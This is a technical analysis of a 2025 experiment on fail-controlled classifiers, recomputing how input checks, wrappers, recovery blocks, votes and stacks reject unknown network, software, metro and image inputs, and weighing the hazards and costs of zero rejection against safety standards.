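A design can reach a high φ_u by rejecting a large share of all inputs, known and unknown. The overall rejection rates from the main experiment give an estimate of how far this happened. On the network data, the Extra Trees check rejected 222 of every 1,000 test records. Of those 1,000, 200 were unknown, and the check rejected 83 percent of them, or 166. The other 56 rejected records must have been known.

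The same calculation for all three tabular datasets gives the following averages. Out of 1,000 test records, 133 are unknown and 867 are known.

| Design | Rejected | Unknown records among them | Known records among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check (Extra Trees) | 138 | 117 | 21 |
| Safety wrapper (LDA and confidence) | 168 | 105 | 63 |
| RB1 | 110 | 101 | 9 |
| Output check | 10 | 1 | 9 |

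RB1 looks better here than in the table of φ_u. It rejected 16 fewer unknown records than the Extra Trees check but also about 12 fewer known ones, and about nine in ten of its rejections were of unknown records. Its overall rate is available only to two decimals, so the true number of rejected known records could be from about 4 to 14. The wrapper rejected three times as many known records as the Extra Trees check but fewer unknown ones, mainly because LDA is the weaker input check. Some rejections of known records were useful, since the forest mislabels some known records too.

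The output check rejected few records, and about a tenth of those were unknown. Unknown records make up 13 percent of the test data, so rejecting the same number at random would have done no worse.

RB1 rejects a record only if Extra Trees and LDA both reject it, so its φ_u also shows how much the two checks overlap. On the network data, both rejected 73 percent of the unknown attacks, compared with about 65 percent if their rejections had been independent. On the software data, LDA rejected at most 50 percent of the unknown errors, and Extra Trees also rejected nearly all of those. This overlap is an advantage for a recovery block because the block keeps only the rejections that its checks share.

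### Why voting did so well on tabular data

Plain voting has the same rates as the Extra Trees check on all three tabular datasets, and weighted voting has almost the same rates as the LDA wrapper. Each voting method therefore seems to have repeated the rejections of one input check and added almost none of its own.

A simple majority of the five members explains why weighted voting rejected roughly what LDA rejected. When only Extra Trees rejects a record, the three remaining members usually agree and outvote it. But when only LDA rejects one, a majority needs the vote of logistic regression, which is often uncertain or wrong.

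The rates for plain voting are harder to explain. With the same five members, no number of required votes gives them easily:

- With two votes required, φ_u would be practically the same as for RB1, or 0.73 on the network data.
- With three, the decision tree, the random forest and XGBoost would have to disagree among themselves on about a third of the unknown software errors.
- With four, the vote would reject whenever either input check did, which gives about 0.88 on the network data instead of 0.83.

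This is a guess, but a vote of three members would fit the results exactly if two of them contained the Extra Trees check. One of those two would use the decision tree, and the third member would be the same tree without a check. If Extra Trees rejected a record, only the third member would vote. If it accepted the record, the two copies of the tree would agree. Khokhar and colleagues do mention three classifiers when they describe the weights.

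The success of voting on tabular data depends on the input checkers, so any doubt about whether those checkers had already learned from the withheld classes applies equally to the voting results.

### Why voting did worse on photographs

The image vote had only three members: DenseNet121 with the ResNet50 input check, InceptionV3 with a confidence check, and the AlexNet wrapper. On Food-101, the DenseNet121 member rejected 86 percent of the altered photographs on its own, but the vote rejected only 25 percent.

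This can happen if two matching votes are enough, because the other two members can still pass a label by agreeing on it when the DenseNet121 member rejects a photograph. If the vote ran on the same photographs as the separate test of the input check, the other two must have done this for at least 61 percent of the altered dishes (86 minus 25). The minimum for Flower is 46 percent. But in the tabular vote, four of the five members contained an input check, so the unchecked tree could not outvote them.

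Weighted voting rejected far more photographs, between 80 and 100 percent. Its threshold was probably so high that all three members had to agree on a label, and a rejection by any one of them would then prevent it.

The recovery blocks rejected even fewer inputs than the plain vote, because a block rejects an input only when every member does. Both image blocks contain DenseNet121 with a confidence check, which rejected 26 percent of the altered dishes, so neither block could exceed that rate. They rejected 12 and 11 percent. Adding the last member of RB2 made little difference because its input check rejected most altered photographs.

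The safety wrapper rejected an input if either of its two checks did. On Flower, the input check rejected 83 percent of the altered photographs and the output check 32 percent. If the checks had rejected photographs independently, the wrapper would have rejected 88 percent, and the published figure is 87. On Food-101, the same calculation gives 90 percent, and the published figure is 89. The output check was therefore about equally likely to reject a photograph whether or not the input check had rejected it.

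All eight designs rejected at least 82 percent of the altered faces in FER2013. Rotation may be one reason, since a face on its side is unusual, while a flower or a plate of food photographed from above has no obvious top or bottom. DenseNet121 may also have often been unsure about ordinary faces, in which case its confidence check's φ_u of 0.90 would be much weaker evidence that the check can pick out unknown inputs. The published tables don't show whether this was so, because they give the check's overall rejection rate only as an average over the three image datasets (0.33).

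### Why the stack rejected photographs but not records

Khokhar and colleagues built the image stack the same way as the tabular one, so a random forest presumably made the final decision in both. Yet the image stack rejected between 20 and 90 percent of the altered photographs, while the tabular one rejected almost nothing.

The most likely explanation is a confidence check on the final forest. Khokhar and colleagues describe the second level of a stack as "yet another FCC" (fail-controlled classifier) when they discuss overhead. With a threshold of 0.8, a forest of 100 trees would reject an input only if at least 21 trees voted against the winning label. The trees rarely disagree that much on tabular data, as the near-zero rates of the output check show. They can split their votes much more easily when there are seven to ten labels and the image classifiers are often wrong.

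If this explanation is right, RB2's zeros in the tabular results have a different cause from the stack's. RB2 cannot reject an input because its last member never does. The stack could reject inputs but almost never did, and a few rejections may have been rounded down to 0.00.

For the stack, then, the size of the sample matters. The experimenters withheld seven classes from the three tabular datasets. Suppose the stack rejected most records from none of them, which the pooled rates suggest unless one class was very small. If the seven classes were independent samples of new attacks and faults, the 95 percent upper limit for the share of new classes that the stack would mostly reject is

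1 − 0.05^(1/7) = 0.35.

The results make it implausible that this stack rejects new classes often, but it could still reject perhaps as many as one in three. The real upper limit is probably somewhat higher because the two kinds of password guessing are so similar.

### Image results that do not fit together

The tabular rates are mostly consistent with the overall results, but some of the image rates are not. The ResNet50 check around DenseNet121 rejected only 3.2 percent of all test photographs, so its average φ_u can be at most 0.16, yet the published rates average 0.89.

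RB2 has the same problem. Its published φ_u rates average 0.37, but it can reject at most about 1 percent of all test photographs, which allows an average φ_u of about 0.05, or 0.075 if the 1 percent was rounded down from almost 1.5.

Both contradictions disappear if the overall figures come from a test set with far fewer unknown photographs. Unknown photographs could make up at most 3.6 percent of that set (0.032/0.89) to fit the input check's figures, and at most about 3 percent to fit RB2's, or 4 percent with the most favourable rounding. The overall figures may come from unaltered photographs alone.

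The description of the test set is also confusing. Khokhar and colleagues state that they altered 40 percent of the test images in the first batch, but also that unknown images make up 20 percent of the test set. If the altered images replaced the originals, the unknown share would be 40 percent. If they supplemented the originals, it would be 0.4/1.4, or 29 percent. Neither calculation gives 20 percent, even before counting the second batch.

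A different setting of the input check could also explain the contradiction. If the overall figures come from unaltered photographs, the check rejected 89 percent of altered photographs and only 3.2 percent of ordinary ones, which would be excellent. If the experimenters used a stricter setting for the separate test, the check may have rejected most ordinary photographs at that setting too. To decide between these explanations, someone would have to run the check on both kinds of photograph at the same threshold.

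The votes on Flower contain a smaller contradiction. DenseNet121's input check rejects 83 percent of the altered flowers. If two votes are enough to pass a label in the plain vote, its φ_u of 0.37 therefore implies that InceptionV3 and AlexNet answered and agreed on at least 46 percent of the photographs. If the combined weight of those two members is also enough in the weighted vote, that vote rejects at most 54 percent. If it is not enough, no label can pass without DenseNet121, so the weighted vote must reject at least 83 percent. Its published rejection rate of 80 percent fits neither case.

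The designs may not all have received the same photographs. The fast gradient sign method uses a particular network's parameters to calculate how to alter an image, and the experimenters used it on AlexNet, DenseNet121, InceptionV3 and VGG11. An image altered to mislead DenseNet121 therefore differs from one altered to mislead InceptionV3, and the article does not specify which version a combination of several networks received. Differences between the photographs could easily explain a gap of three percentage points, but they could hardly explain why an input check rejected more than five times as many unknown photographs as its overall rate allows.

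The image results are still useful for comparing broad types of design. As expected, the published rates show recovery blocks rejecting fewer inputs than their members and wrappers rejecting more than their separate checks. But the exact values for the ResNet50 check and the designs that contain it are too uncertain for an engineer to rely on.

### Evidence from other tests

In *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) study the case missing from this experiment, a new class for a classifier with many labels. They introduce UIMNET, a test-bed on the scale of ImageNet, which is a very large collection of labelled photographs. They argue that machine learning algorithms lack reliable estimates of their own uncertainty and so make wrong and overconfident decisions on classes absent from training. In their view, earlier work relied on small datasets with little or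 no difference between training and test classes. The image half of the 2025 experiment has the same limitation, because its training and test classes are identical.

This gives some reason to expect that checks, at least those that use only the classifier's confidence, will reject new classes less often than altered photographs. A noisy or oddly coloured picture differs from the training data across the whole image, while a sharp photograph of a tenth flower species may differ only in the shape of its petals.

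A comparison of detection methods also needs enough datasets. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared methods on convolutional networks trained from scratch and on a vision transformer already trained on other images. The networks learned to classify images from four collections of small photographs. The researchers used CLIP, a model that represents images by their content, to group the unknown datasets by how far they had shifted from the training images. One of their main measures is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among accepted inputs against the share of inputs accepted at each possible threshold. A method therefore scores worse when it accepts inputs that the network misclassifies, and not only when it fails to recognise unknown ones.

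They also ranked the methods and corrected for making many comparisons at once. The 2025 experiment needs such a correction too, because its eight designs form 28 pairs. If the designs did not really differ and each pair had a 5 percent chance of showing a false difference, the comparisons would produce 1.4 false differences on average. Even without a correction, three datasets are too few for a ranking. If two designs are equally good, the probability that one of them wins on all three is 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25. With the significance level divided by the number of pairs, a simple test of this kind would require at least 11 datasets, and with exactly 11, one design would have to beat the other on all of them.

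The choice of network can also change a ranking. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski compared three variations of convolutional networks based on the ResNet-101 and ResNet-110 designs, and found that the usual measures of detection were unstable across them. One of those measures is the share of unknown inputs rejected when the threshold lets 95 percent of known inputs pass, written here as φ_u at a φ_k of 0.05.

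In the 2025 image tests, the rates for single-classifier designs all come from DenseNet121. A different network could easily reverse small differences, such as the one on Food-101 between the input check (0.86) and the wrapper (0.89), but it is much less likely to close the gap between the wrapper and RB2 (0.11).

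## Is zero rejection on unknown inputs a hazard?

On tabular data, the longer recovery block (RB2) and the stack rejected practically no unknown records. Khokhar and colleagues warn that this could lead to "unhandled misclassifications", which are wrong labels that the rest of the system accepts as sound, so that no fallback starts. They do not report how many of the labels were in fact wrong. Written out in full, the argument that such a system is a hazard has five premises:

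1. Unknown inputs will occur in operation.
2. A system with φ_u = 0 answers all of them.
3. Many of those answers are wrong.
4. The surrounding system cannot tell the wrong answers from sound ones.
5. Some of the wrong answers cause harm.

The premises work like factors in a product. Let u be the share of wrong answers that nothing else in the system catches, and h the share of those that cause harm. Among N inputs, the expected number of harmful errors on unknown inputs is

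N × π × (1 − φ_u − α_u) × u × h.

Rejecting unknown inputs is one way to keep this number small. It can also be small because unknown inputs are rare, the system labels them correctly, other safeguards are in place, or the errors are harmless. A system that never rejects unknown inputs (φ_u = 0) has to rely on these other factors.

### Whether unknown inputs occur and get an answer

Machine learning usually assumes that a system will operate on data from the same distribution as its training data. Khokhar and colleagues think this holds only for a very small group of static, standalone systems, and point out that even systems that hardly change receive anomalous inputs without any attacker. An intrusion detector is almost certain to receive unknown inputs, because an attacker who knows which attacks it has learned has every reason to try a different one. A machine that sorts parts from a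 single factory might go for years without an unknown input. Designers can also lower π by restricting use, for instance by keeping an automated car off the road in weather absent from its training data.

The dispute is about how often unknown inputs occur, which is hard to measure. If engineers inspect 3,000 inputs from operation and find no unknown ones, the 95 percent upper limit for their frequency, π, is about 1 in 1,000. But someone has to inspect those inputs, and a system that never rejects doesn't produce the list of candidates that rejections would provide. The claim that unknown inputs are rare is therefore likely to stay untested in systems that never reject, even though they depend on it.

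The second premise is true by definition. It will hold for every future input to the tabular RB2, which cannot reject. The stack's zero rejection rate is only a measurement, so it may not hold for future inputs. The image versions of both designs did reject some unknown inputs, so this form of the argument does not apply to them.

### How many of the answers are wrong

If φ_u = 0, then ε_u = 1 − α_u, so zero rejection alone allows any error rate from 0 to 1. Khokhar and colleagues published φ_u without α_u or ε_u, but their other figures set limits on how often the random forest mislabelled the unknown records when it ran without any check.

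Take the Extra Trees input check around the forest. It rejects a share φ_u of the unknown inputs. The forest would have been right on some of the rejected inputs, and these make up a share φ_c of the whole test set. Even if all of them were unknown, they could be no more than φ_c/π of the unknown inputs. The forest must have mislabelled all the other unknown inputs that the check rejected. Therefore

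ε_u ≥ φ_u − φ_c/π,

where φ_u describes the check and ε_u the forest alone.

On the metro data (MetroPT), the check rejected 12.6 percent of the test set, including all the oil leaks, which made up 12 percent. The forest had mislabelled 99.6 percent of the rejected inputs. The rejected inputs it labelled correctly were therefore φ_c = 0.126 × 0.004, or about 0.0005, of the test set, so the lower limit on the share of leaks it mislabelled is 1 − 0.0005/0.12, or 0.996. The published φ_u of 1.00 may have been rounded up from 0.995, so it is safer to conclude that the forest mislabelled at least about 99 percent of the leaks.

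ε_u also has two upper limits. Each of the forest's errors on unknown inputs is either an error that the check rejected or an unknown input that it accepted, so ε_u is at most φ_m/π + (1 − φ_u). It is also at most ε/π, because the forest cannot make more errors on unknown inputs than in total. The next table gives the smaller of the two limits.

| Dataset | π | φ_u of the check | φ_c | φ_m | Forest's ε_u, at least | Forest's ε_u, at most |
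|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetroPT | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.0005 | 0.126 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| ARANCINO (software errors) | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.022 | 0.044 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| CICIDS18 (network attacks) | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.124 | 0.098 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

So the premise that many answers are wrong holds for the forest on all three datasets, but to very different degrees. The forest missed almost every oil leak and more than half of the new software errors. It classified at least 38 percent, and possibly as many as 79 percent, of the new network attacks as anomalies.

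Naive Bayes fits the argument less well. On the network data it mislabelled 26.9 percent of all inputs, more than twice as many as the forest. But it had mislabelled only 7 percent of the inputs that the check rejected, so by the same reasoning it mislabelled at most about 25 percent of the new attacks. It must then have mislabelled at least 27 percent of the known inputs, so it did slightly better on the unknown ones. A classifier that labels too much traffic as attacks would produce this pattern, since all the unknown records were attacks.

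These limits assume that the unknown records in the separate test were the same ones as in the mixed test set. For tabular data, the published figures are consistent with this, because π·φ_u does not exceed the check's overall rejection rate in any dataset. For images it does, so the method cannot be used there. Rounding could also change the limits slightly. If the unknown share in ARANCINO is really 7.5 percent, the lower limit could fall to about 0.51, and similar rounding could reduce the one for CICIDS18 to about 0.19. The forest's error on MetroPT is 12.3 percent in the article's text and 12.6 percent in its table, but the lower limits do not use this number.

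### Two systems that never reject oil leaks

RB2 and the stack contain the same five members, and both have a φ_u of 0.00 on MetroPT, but their outputs are very different.

The shorter recovery block, RB1, rejected 98 percent of the oil leaks. RB2 labels those leaks with a decision tree that has no input check, and the method above shows that this tree mislabels about 99 percent of all leaks. The leaks that RB1 rejected and the leaks that the tree mislabels must overlap on at least 0.98 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.97 of all leaks, or about 0.96 allowing for rounding. RB2 therefore called at least about 96 percent of the leaks normal. This is consistent with Khokhar and colleagues' finding that RB2's overall accuracy was similar to that of the forest, which also missed the leaks.

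For the stack, the limit comes from its overall accuracy. Its errors on unknown inputs are part of all its errors, which cannot exceed 1 − α_w, so

ε_u ≤ (1 − α_w)/π.

Khokhar and colleagues describe the stack's accuracy on MetroPT as near perfect, but they show it only in a chart, without the number. If the accuracy was 0.99, the stack mislabelled at most 8.3 percent of the leaks. It could have mislabelled more than half of them only if its accuracy was below 0.94, which few people would call near perfect.

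So one system with φ_u = 0 was wrong on nearly every leak, while another was right on nearly every one. Zero rejection therefore does not always mean many wrong answers, although it did for RB2.

There is some reason to doubt that the stack handled an unknown input, though. According to Khokhar and colleagues, its second level learned that a rejection by the members probably means an anomaly. It must have learned this from known inputs, but on MetroPT the Extra Trees check rejected hardly any of those. Its rejections made up 12.6 percent of the test set, as did the forest's errors, and the leaks made up about 12 percent, so these may be almost exactly the same records. The other input check, LDA, rejected known records that made up about 6 percent of the test set, but the forest had labelled nearly all of them correctly. A few hundred rejected air leaks could still have been enough to teach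 the second level the rule. Some component may also have seen oil leaks during training, a possibility already raised about the input checkers. In that case the stack's accuracy is real but isn't evidence about unknown inputs.

On the other two datasets, the limit is too loose to be useful. The stack seems to have been more accurate than the forest on both, but this shows only that it mislabelled fewer than about 78 percent of the unknown software errors and fewer than about 62 percent of the new attacks.

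### Whether anyone notices, and what it costs

A wrong "normal" label looks the same as a correct one. Passing on the classifier's confidence would not have helped with the oil leaks, because the forest gave nearly all of its wrong labels a probability of at least 0.8. Waiting for several labels in a row to agree would not help either, because the forest gave almost every record of a leak the same wrong label. Raising an alarm at a single "failure" label might catch a long leak if the forest got even one record in 200 right, but this would work only if false alarms on normal records were much rarer than that.

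Other parts of the system may have independent information. A car can compare a speed limit sign with its map, and a metro operator may notice an oil leak during routine maintenance. If such a safeguard reliably catches the wrong labels, u is close to zero and the argument fails. But the safeguard is then a check outside the classifier, and engineers should test it on unknown inputs in the same way. They cannot assume that it exists, because a wrong label does not prompt anyone to check it.

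The harm depends on which wrong label an unknown input gets. All the unknown tabular records were attacks, software errors or failures, so every wrong label on them was a missed anomaly. A test with harmless novelties, such as unusual traffic from a new version of a program, would have produced false alarms instead, which usually do less harm. If a system takes the cautious action for everything unfamiliar, it can have φ_u = 0 and do little damage. A stack comes close to this if it applies the anomaly label to whatever its members reject. A traffic-sign classifier has no cautious label, because any of its labels may be dangerous.

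### The case for catching errors instead of novelties

Guérin and colleagues would object to the whole discussion of φ_u, because they think a monitor's only job is to discard wrong predictions, whether or not the input is new. By this standard, the stack's zero rejection on MetroPT is not a fault. If a classifier labels the oil leaks correctly, an ideal monitor accepts those labels.

Their experiments support this by measuring what a perfect novelty detector would achieve. They paired each of three collections of small images with nine sets of unknown images and used two neural networks, which gave 54 tests. In each test they simulated a detector that rejects every unknown image and no known one, then measured the share of the network's errors it caught. The median share was below 0.93 when the unknown images showed new classes, and lower still for changes in appearance and for attacks.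 All the errors the detector missed were on known images.

The perfect detector also discarded many right answers when the images' appearance changed. One network labelled 93.7 percent of its ordinary test images correctly. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness, its accuracy fell to 80.4 percent, and as they brightened the images further it fell to 55.2 and then 37.9 percent. There is no obvious brightness at which an image becomes unknown. If images at double brightness count as unknown, a perfect detector rejects all of them, discarding about four right answers for every wrong one.

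The case becomes much stronger outside the laboratory. Unknown images were plentiful in these tests, which combined whole sets of known and unknown images. Suppose the same network still mislabels 6.3 percent of ordinary images, but only one in every 1,000 inputs is an image of a new class. Among a million inputs, it makes about 62,900 errors on known images and 1,000 on unknown ones. The perfect novelty detector would then catch only 1.6 percent of all errors. An engineer who can reject only a limited number of inputs would do far better to reject images of known classes that the network is likely to mislabel.

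Aiming to catch errors can also change how engineers build a monitor. Guérin and colleagues fitted one kind of monitor to the training data twice, once with all the examples and once without those the network mislabels. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 0.75 to 0.77, while the share of rejected inputs that the network had mislabelled stayed at about 0.68. The gain is small but consistent across the tests. Someone concerned only with novelty would have no reason to try this, since the mislabelled examples are training data too.

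### Why one right answer does not settle the matter

Guérin and colleagues concede that a classifier cannot be right about a class it has no label for, such as the tenth flower species. On such inputs, detecting novelties and detecting errors are the same task. They also recommend including unknown inputs when testing how well a monitor detects errors. The disagreement is therefore about unknown inputs for which the classifier has a correct label, such as a new attack given to a two-label detector.

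For those inputs, their advice depends on being able to count the errors. This is easy with a labelled test set but impossible for a kind of input that nobody has collected yet. On MetroPT, the stack succeeded with one withheld class, the oil leak. Even if the oil leak were a random draw from all new kinds of failure, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the stack would mostly label inputs correctly for at least 5 percent of new kinds. Khokhar, whose doctoral thesis includes the same experiments, similarly concedes there that the altered photographs are meant to illustrate unknown inputs and do not represent all of them.

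The same reply also applies to rejection. An input check that rejected every oil leak may accept the next kind of failure, and a test on a single withheld class is equally weak evidence for that check. Neither a measured α_u nor a measured φ_u is a safe estimate for the next kind of unknown input.

An unknown input causes an error only if the system accepts it and labels it wrongly. RB2 accepts every input, so its safety on each new kind depends entirely on whether the label is correct. A system with a working input check still has some chance of rejecting an input that would be labelled wrongly. The check and the classifier can both fail on the same input, such as an attack that looks exactly like normal traffic. But the check only has to detect that the input looks different from the training data, while the classifier has to place it on the right side of a boundary learned without any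 such examples.

For a classifier with many specific labels, φ_u = 0 is a hazard wherever unknown inputs occur and wrong labels can do harm. For a two-label detector, it is better described as a gap in the evidence. The detector may well label the next unknown input correctly, but nothing in its design protects against a wrong label.

### The size of the exposure

Suppose a system processes a million inputs, 0.1 percent of which are unknown and have no correct label among those it can assign. If it rejects none of the unknown inputs (φ_u = 0), it passes on 1,000 wrong labels for them. With φ_u = 0.83, the rate of the Extra Trees check on new network attacks, it passes on 170.

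Overall accuracy barely changes. If the classifier is right on 95 percent of the known inputs and the check rejects none of them, both systems output 949,050 correct labels. These make up 94.91 percent of all the labels the first system outputs and 94.98 percent for the second. In a test with 10,000 inputs, chance can easily shift the measured accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, so an ordinary test would not reveal the difference.

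How much the 1,000 errors matter depends on how many errors the system makes on known inputs.

| Error rate on known inputs | Errors on known inputs | Share of all errors that fall on unknown inputs, φ_u = 0 | The same share, φ_u = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 2% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 50% | 15% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 91% | 63% |

This partly settles the dispute with Guérin and colleagues. They are right to put errors on known inputs first for a classifier that mislabels 5 percent of them. Once the error rate on known inputs falls below the share of unknown inputs, most of the remaining errors are on unknown inputs, and further improvement on known ones achieves little. Critical systems need very low error rates, so φ_u matters more as their designers reduce errors on known inputs.

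A thousand wrong labels could come from a thousand separate incidents or from one oil leak that produced a thousand records, so the number of errors does not show how many accidents occurred. If the check rejects 83 percent of the records of every leak, it will almost certainly reject one of the first few, and the operator will learn of the leak early. The average rejection rate could also be 0.83 if the check rejects all the records of some kinds of failure and none of others, but then the remaining 170 errors may all come from one failure that nobody notices from beginning to end.

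### What standards and guidance require

The main standard on this subject for road vehicles is ISO 21448, which covers dangers that arise from the limits of a system's performance (the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF). As Khokhar describes it, the standard sorts situations by whether they are known and whether the system behaves safely in them. Developers have to reduce the unsafe situations, both known and unknown, until the failures they cause are acceptably rare. Khokhar counts a misclassification as safe if the system flags it as suspect, rejects it and handles the rejection adequately.

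This does not rule out a system with φ_u = 0, because a correct label for an unknown input is also safe. But such a system never rejects unknown inputs, so every wrong label it gives them stays in the unsafe group unless another component catches it.

Khokhar gives the example of a component allowed at most one wrong output in 100,000, and notes that a classifier could meet this limit while being right only 20 percent of the time, as long as it rejected everything else. For the million inputs above, the limit allows 10 wrong labels. The system with φ_u = 0 gives 100 times that many on unknown inputs alone, and the system with φ_u = 0.83 gives 17 times that many. Meeting the limit would require φ_u to be at least 0.99, even with no errors on known inputs. The tabular experiment withheld seven kinds of input, but if a check rejects each new kind either entirely or not at all, demonstrating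 a φ_u of 0.99 with 95 percent confidence would require about 300 independent new kinds, all of them rejected.

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) names three things to monitor while a machine learning system operates: the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation. Monitoring the input means checking whether it belongs to the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the developers designed the system. This check can miss novel inputs. A runway with unusual markings, seen in permitted weather, may lie within the design domain and still be unlike anything in the training data.

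The paper proposes checking the model's internal representation and discarding the prediction if the features that the model normally relies on are missing, even when the image looks valid and the output is confident. It calls such inputs "out-of-model-scope", but Guérin and colleagues use that term for inputs that the model gets wrong. An input may fit the first definition and not the second, because a model may classify it correctly even when those features are missing.

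The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives more general guidance in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Under a safety measure reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.6*, developers should demonstrate that a system "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". The measure also mentions real-time monitoring and response times for failures. Its wording may change, since NIST's *Manage* page says version 1.0 of the framework is being updated.

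Measure 2.6 sets no minimum for φ_u, and it applies to the whole AI system, so a classifier that never rejects could still be part of a system that satisfies the measure. The developers would have to show that something else recognises when the classifier is beyond its limits, or that its wrong answers there do no harm. For RB2 on the metro data, they would need to explain how anyone would discover an oil leak that the recovery block had labelled normal.

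## Restoring rejection and what it costs

An engineer can make the tabular RB2 reject unknown inputs again by changing its last member or by adding a check outside the block. The next table gives φ_u for the original block and three changed versions, based on the published rates of their parts.

| Version of RB2 | Network attacks | Software errors | Metro failures | Share of all test inputs rejected |
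|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Without the unchecked decision tree (RB1) | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 11% |
| With a confidence-checked random forest instead of the tree | 0.00 | at most 0.04 | 0.00 | at most 1% |
| With an Extra Trees check that can overrule the block | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 14% |

The random forest achieves almost nothing because its confidence check hardly ever rejects unknown inputs. A recovery block therefore needs a last member that actually rejects unknown inputs in tests, not just one that can reject.

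Removing the tree loses fewer right answers than one might expect. Averaged over the three datasets, the tree mislabels 10.4 percent of the test inputs. The Extra Trees check catches errors on 8.8 percent of all inputs, and the LDA check on 7.6 percent, so the errors that both checks catch make up between 8.8 + 7.6 − 10.4 = 6.0 percent and 7.6 percent of the inputs. RB1 rejects the 11 percent that both checks reject. The tree is wrong on between about 55 and 69 percent of these, so when RB2 reaches its last member, the label it outputs is wrong more often than right.

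### Overruling the combination

An input check with a veto works outside the combination, so it can protect either a vote or a stack. Whatever the members do, the whole system's φ_u and φ_k are at least as high as the check's, so the system also inherits all the check's false alarms. The veto doesn't help with new kinds of input that the check misses.

Adding a veto to a stack can discard many correct labels. On the metro data, a veto by Extra Trees would reject 12.6 percent of the test set, and the stack would have labeled most of those inputs correctly.

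With two labels, an engineer can restrict the veto to the label that is more dangerous to get wrong. When the check rejects an input, the system still outputs the stack's label if it is "anomaly", but rejects the input if the label is "normal". The oil leaks would keep their correct labels, and the check would still protect against a future leak that the stack labels as normal. Harmless novelties that the stack labels as anomalies would still cause false alarms.

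### Teaching a stack to reject

A second-level classifier can learn a "reject" label only from examples of when to use it. If the examples are known inputs that the members mislabel, it learns to recognise ambiguity. To teach it about new attacks, an engineer can use the known ones in turn:

1. Train the members without attack a1.
2. Run them on records of a1, and give the resulting outputs the label "reject".
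3. Repeat this with a2, a3 and so on.
4. Train the second level on these examples together with ordinary ones.
5. Test the stack on an attack absent from every step.

This requires retraining the members once for each attack. It would not work on the metro data, because the oil leaks are set aside for the final test and the only other failures are air leaks. Without the air leaks, the members would have no failures to train on.

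Giving the second level an input check's score along with the members' outputs would also help, because those outputs alone may not show that an attack is new.

### The price at which rejection pays

How readily a system should reject depends on what errors and rejections cost. Suppose that a right label costs nothing, a wrong label costs C_e and a rejection costs C_r. If the label is wrong with probability p, accepting it has an expected cost of p·C_e, while rejecting it costs C_r for certain. Rejection is cheaper when

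p·C_e > C_r, or p > C_r/C_e.

If an error carries a loss of 100 and a rejection a loss of 5, rejecting an input gives a lower expected loss when the chance of error is above 5 percent. The confidence threshold should then be 0.95, provided that the confidence is an accurate probability. The threshold of 0.8 in the 2025 experiment would be right if the loss from a rejection were one fifth of the loss from an error.

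Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, whose 1957 and 1970 papers Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues cite as the origin of most work on rejection. Only the ratio of the costs matters, as *How do you feel?* (2023) also finds for hate speech detection. As the cost of an error rises relative to that of a rejection, the best threshold approaches 1 and the system rejects almost everything.

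One kind of error may be worse than another. Suppose a missed attack has a loss of 100, a false alarm 10 and a rejection 5, and let p now be the probability of an attack. The expected loss is 100p for the label "normal" and 10(1 − p) for "attack". Both are greater than 5 only when p is between 0.05 and 0.5, so the system should reject in that range and raise an alarm above it. If the loss from a rejection were more than 100 × 10/110, or about 9.1, one of the labels would always have a lower expected loss than rejecting.

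*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection* (2023) sets a stricter limit: a rejection may cost no more than the average cost of giving every input the same label. If 1 percent of records are attacks, calling everything normal costs 1 per record. A rejection cost of 5 exceeds this limit, but rejecting can still lower the expected cost for the few records whose probability p of being an attack is between 0.05 and 0.5.

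### What the 2025 rejections bought

On the network data, the Extra Trees wrapper cut the random forest's errors from 12.3 to 2.5 percent by rejecting 22.3 percent of the inputs, but 56 percent of those rejections were needless because the random forest had classified the inputs correctly. Khokhar and colleagues warn that the reduction in errors may not justify so many rejections.

At costs of 100 and 5 it is not. Per 1,000 inputs, the forest alone costs 123 × 100 = 12,300, while the wrapped forest costs 25 × 100 + 223 × 5 = 3,615. More generally, a check saves φ_m·C_e and costs φ·C_r, so it pays when

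φ_m/φ > C_r/C_e.

The φ_m ratio is therefore the rejection cost at which a check breaks even, as a share of the cost of an error. For this wrapper it is 0.44, so the wrapper would still reduce the total cost if each rejection cost 43. The next table applies the same costs to other checks, per 1,000 inputs.

| Check added | Rejections | Errors caught | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around the random forest, network data | 223 | 98 | 8,685 |
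| Extra Trees around the random forest, metro data | 126 | about 126 | about 11,900 |
| Extra Trees around naive Bayes, network data | 222 | about 16 | about 450 |
| Confidence check on logistic regression, network data | 621 | 228 | 19,695 |
| Extra Trees added to that confidence check | 102 more | about 2 more | −310 |

The last row shows why an engineer should evaluate each addition separately. The complete wrapper around logistic regression still saves a lot, but it would save more without its input check.

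The costs assigned to errors and rejections can also change which classifier is best. With only a confidence check, logistic regression costs 17 × 100 + 621 × 5 = 4,805 on the network data and the random forest about 12,300, although the forest makes half as many errors when neither has a check. *Bringing Machine Learning Classifiers Into Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sayin, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation by cost often selects different classifiers than standard measures do. An earlier paper, *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models* (Sayin, Yang and colleagues), explains that choosing a model by accuracy treats errors as no more costly than rejections, since a wrong answer and no answer both score zero.

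Rejections catch errors less often on photographs. In the flower tests, only about 40 percent of the rejections by AlexNet's confidence check and wrappers caught errors, and about 30 percent did for DenseNet121. Even so, these checks would be worthwhile if an error counted as five times as bad as a rejection.

### Why the chance of error is hard to estimate

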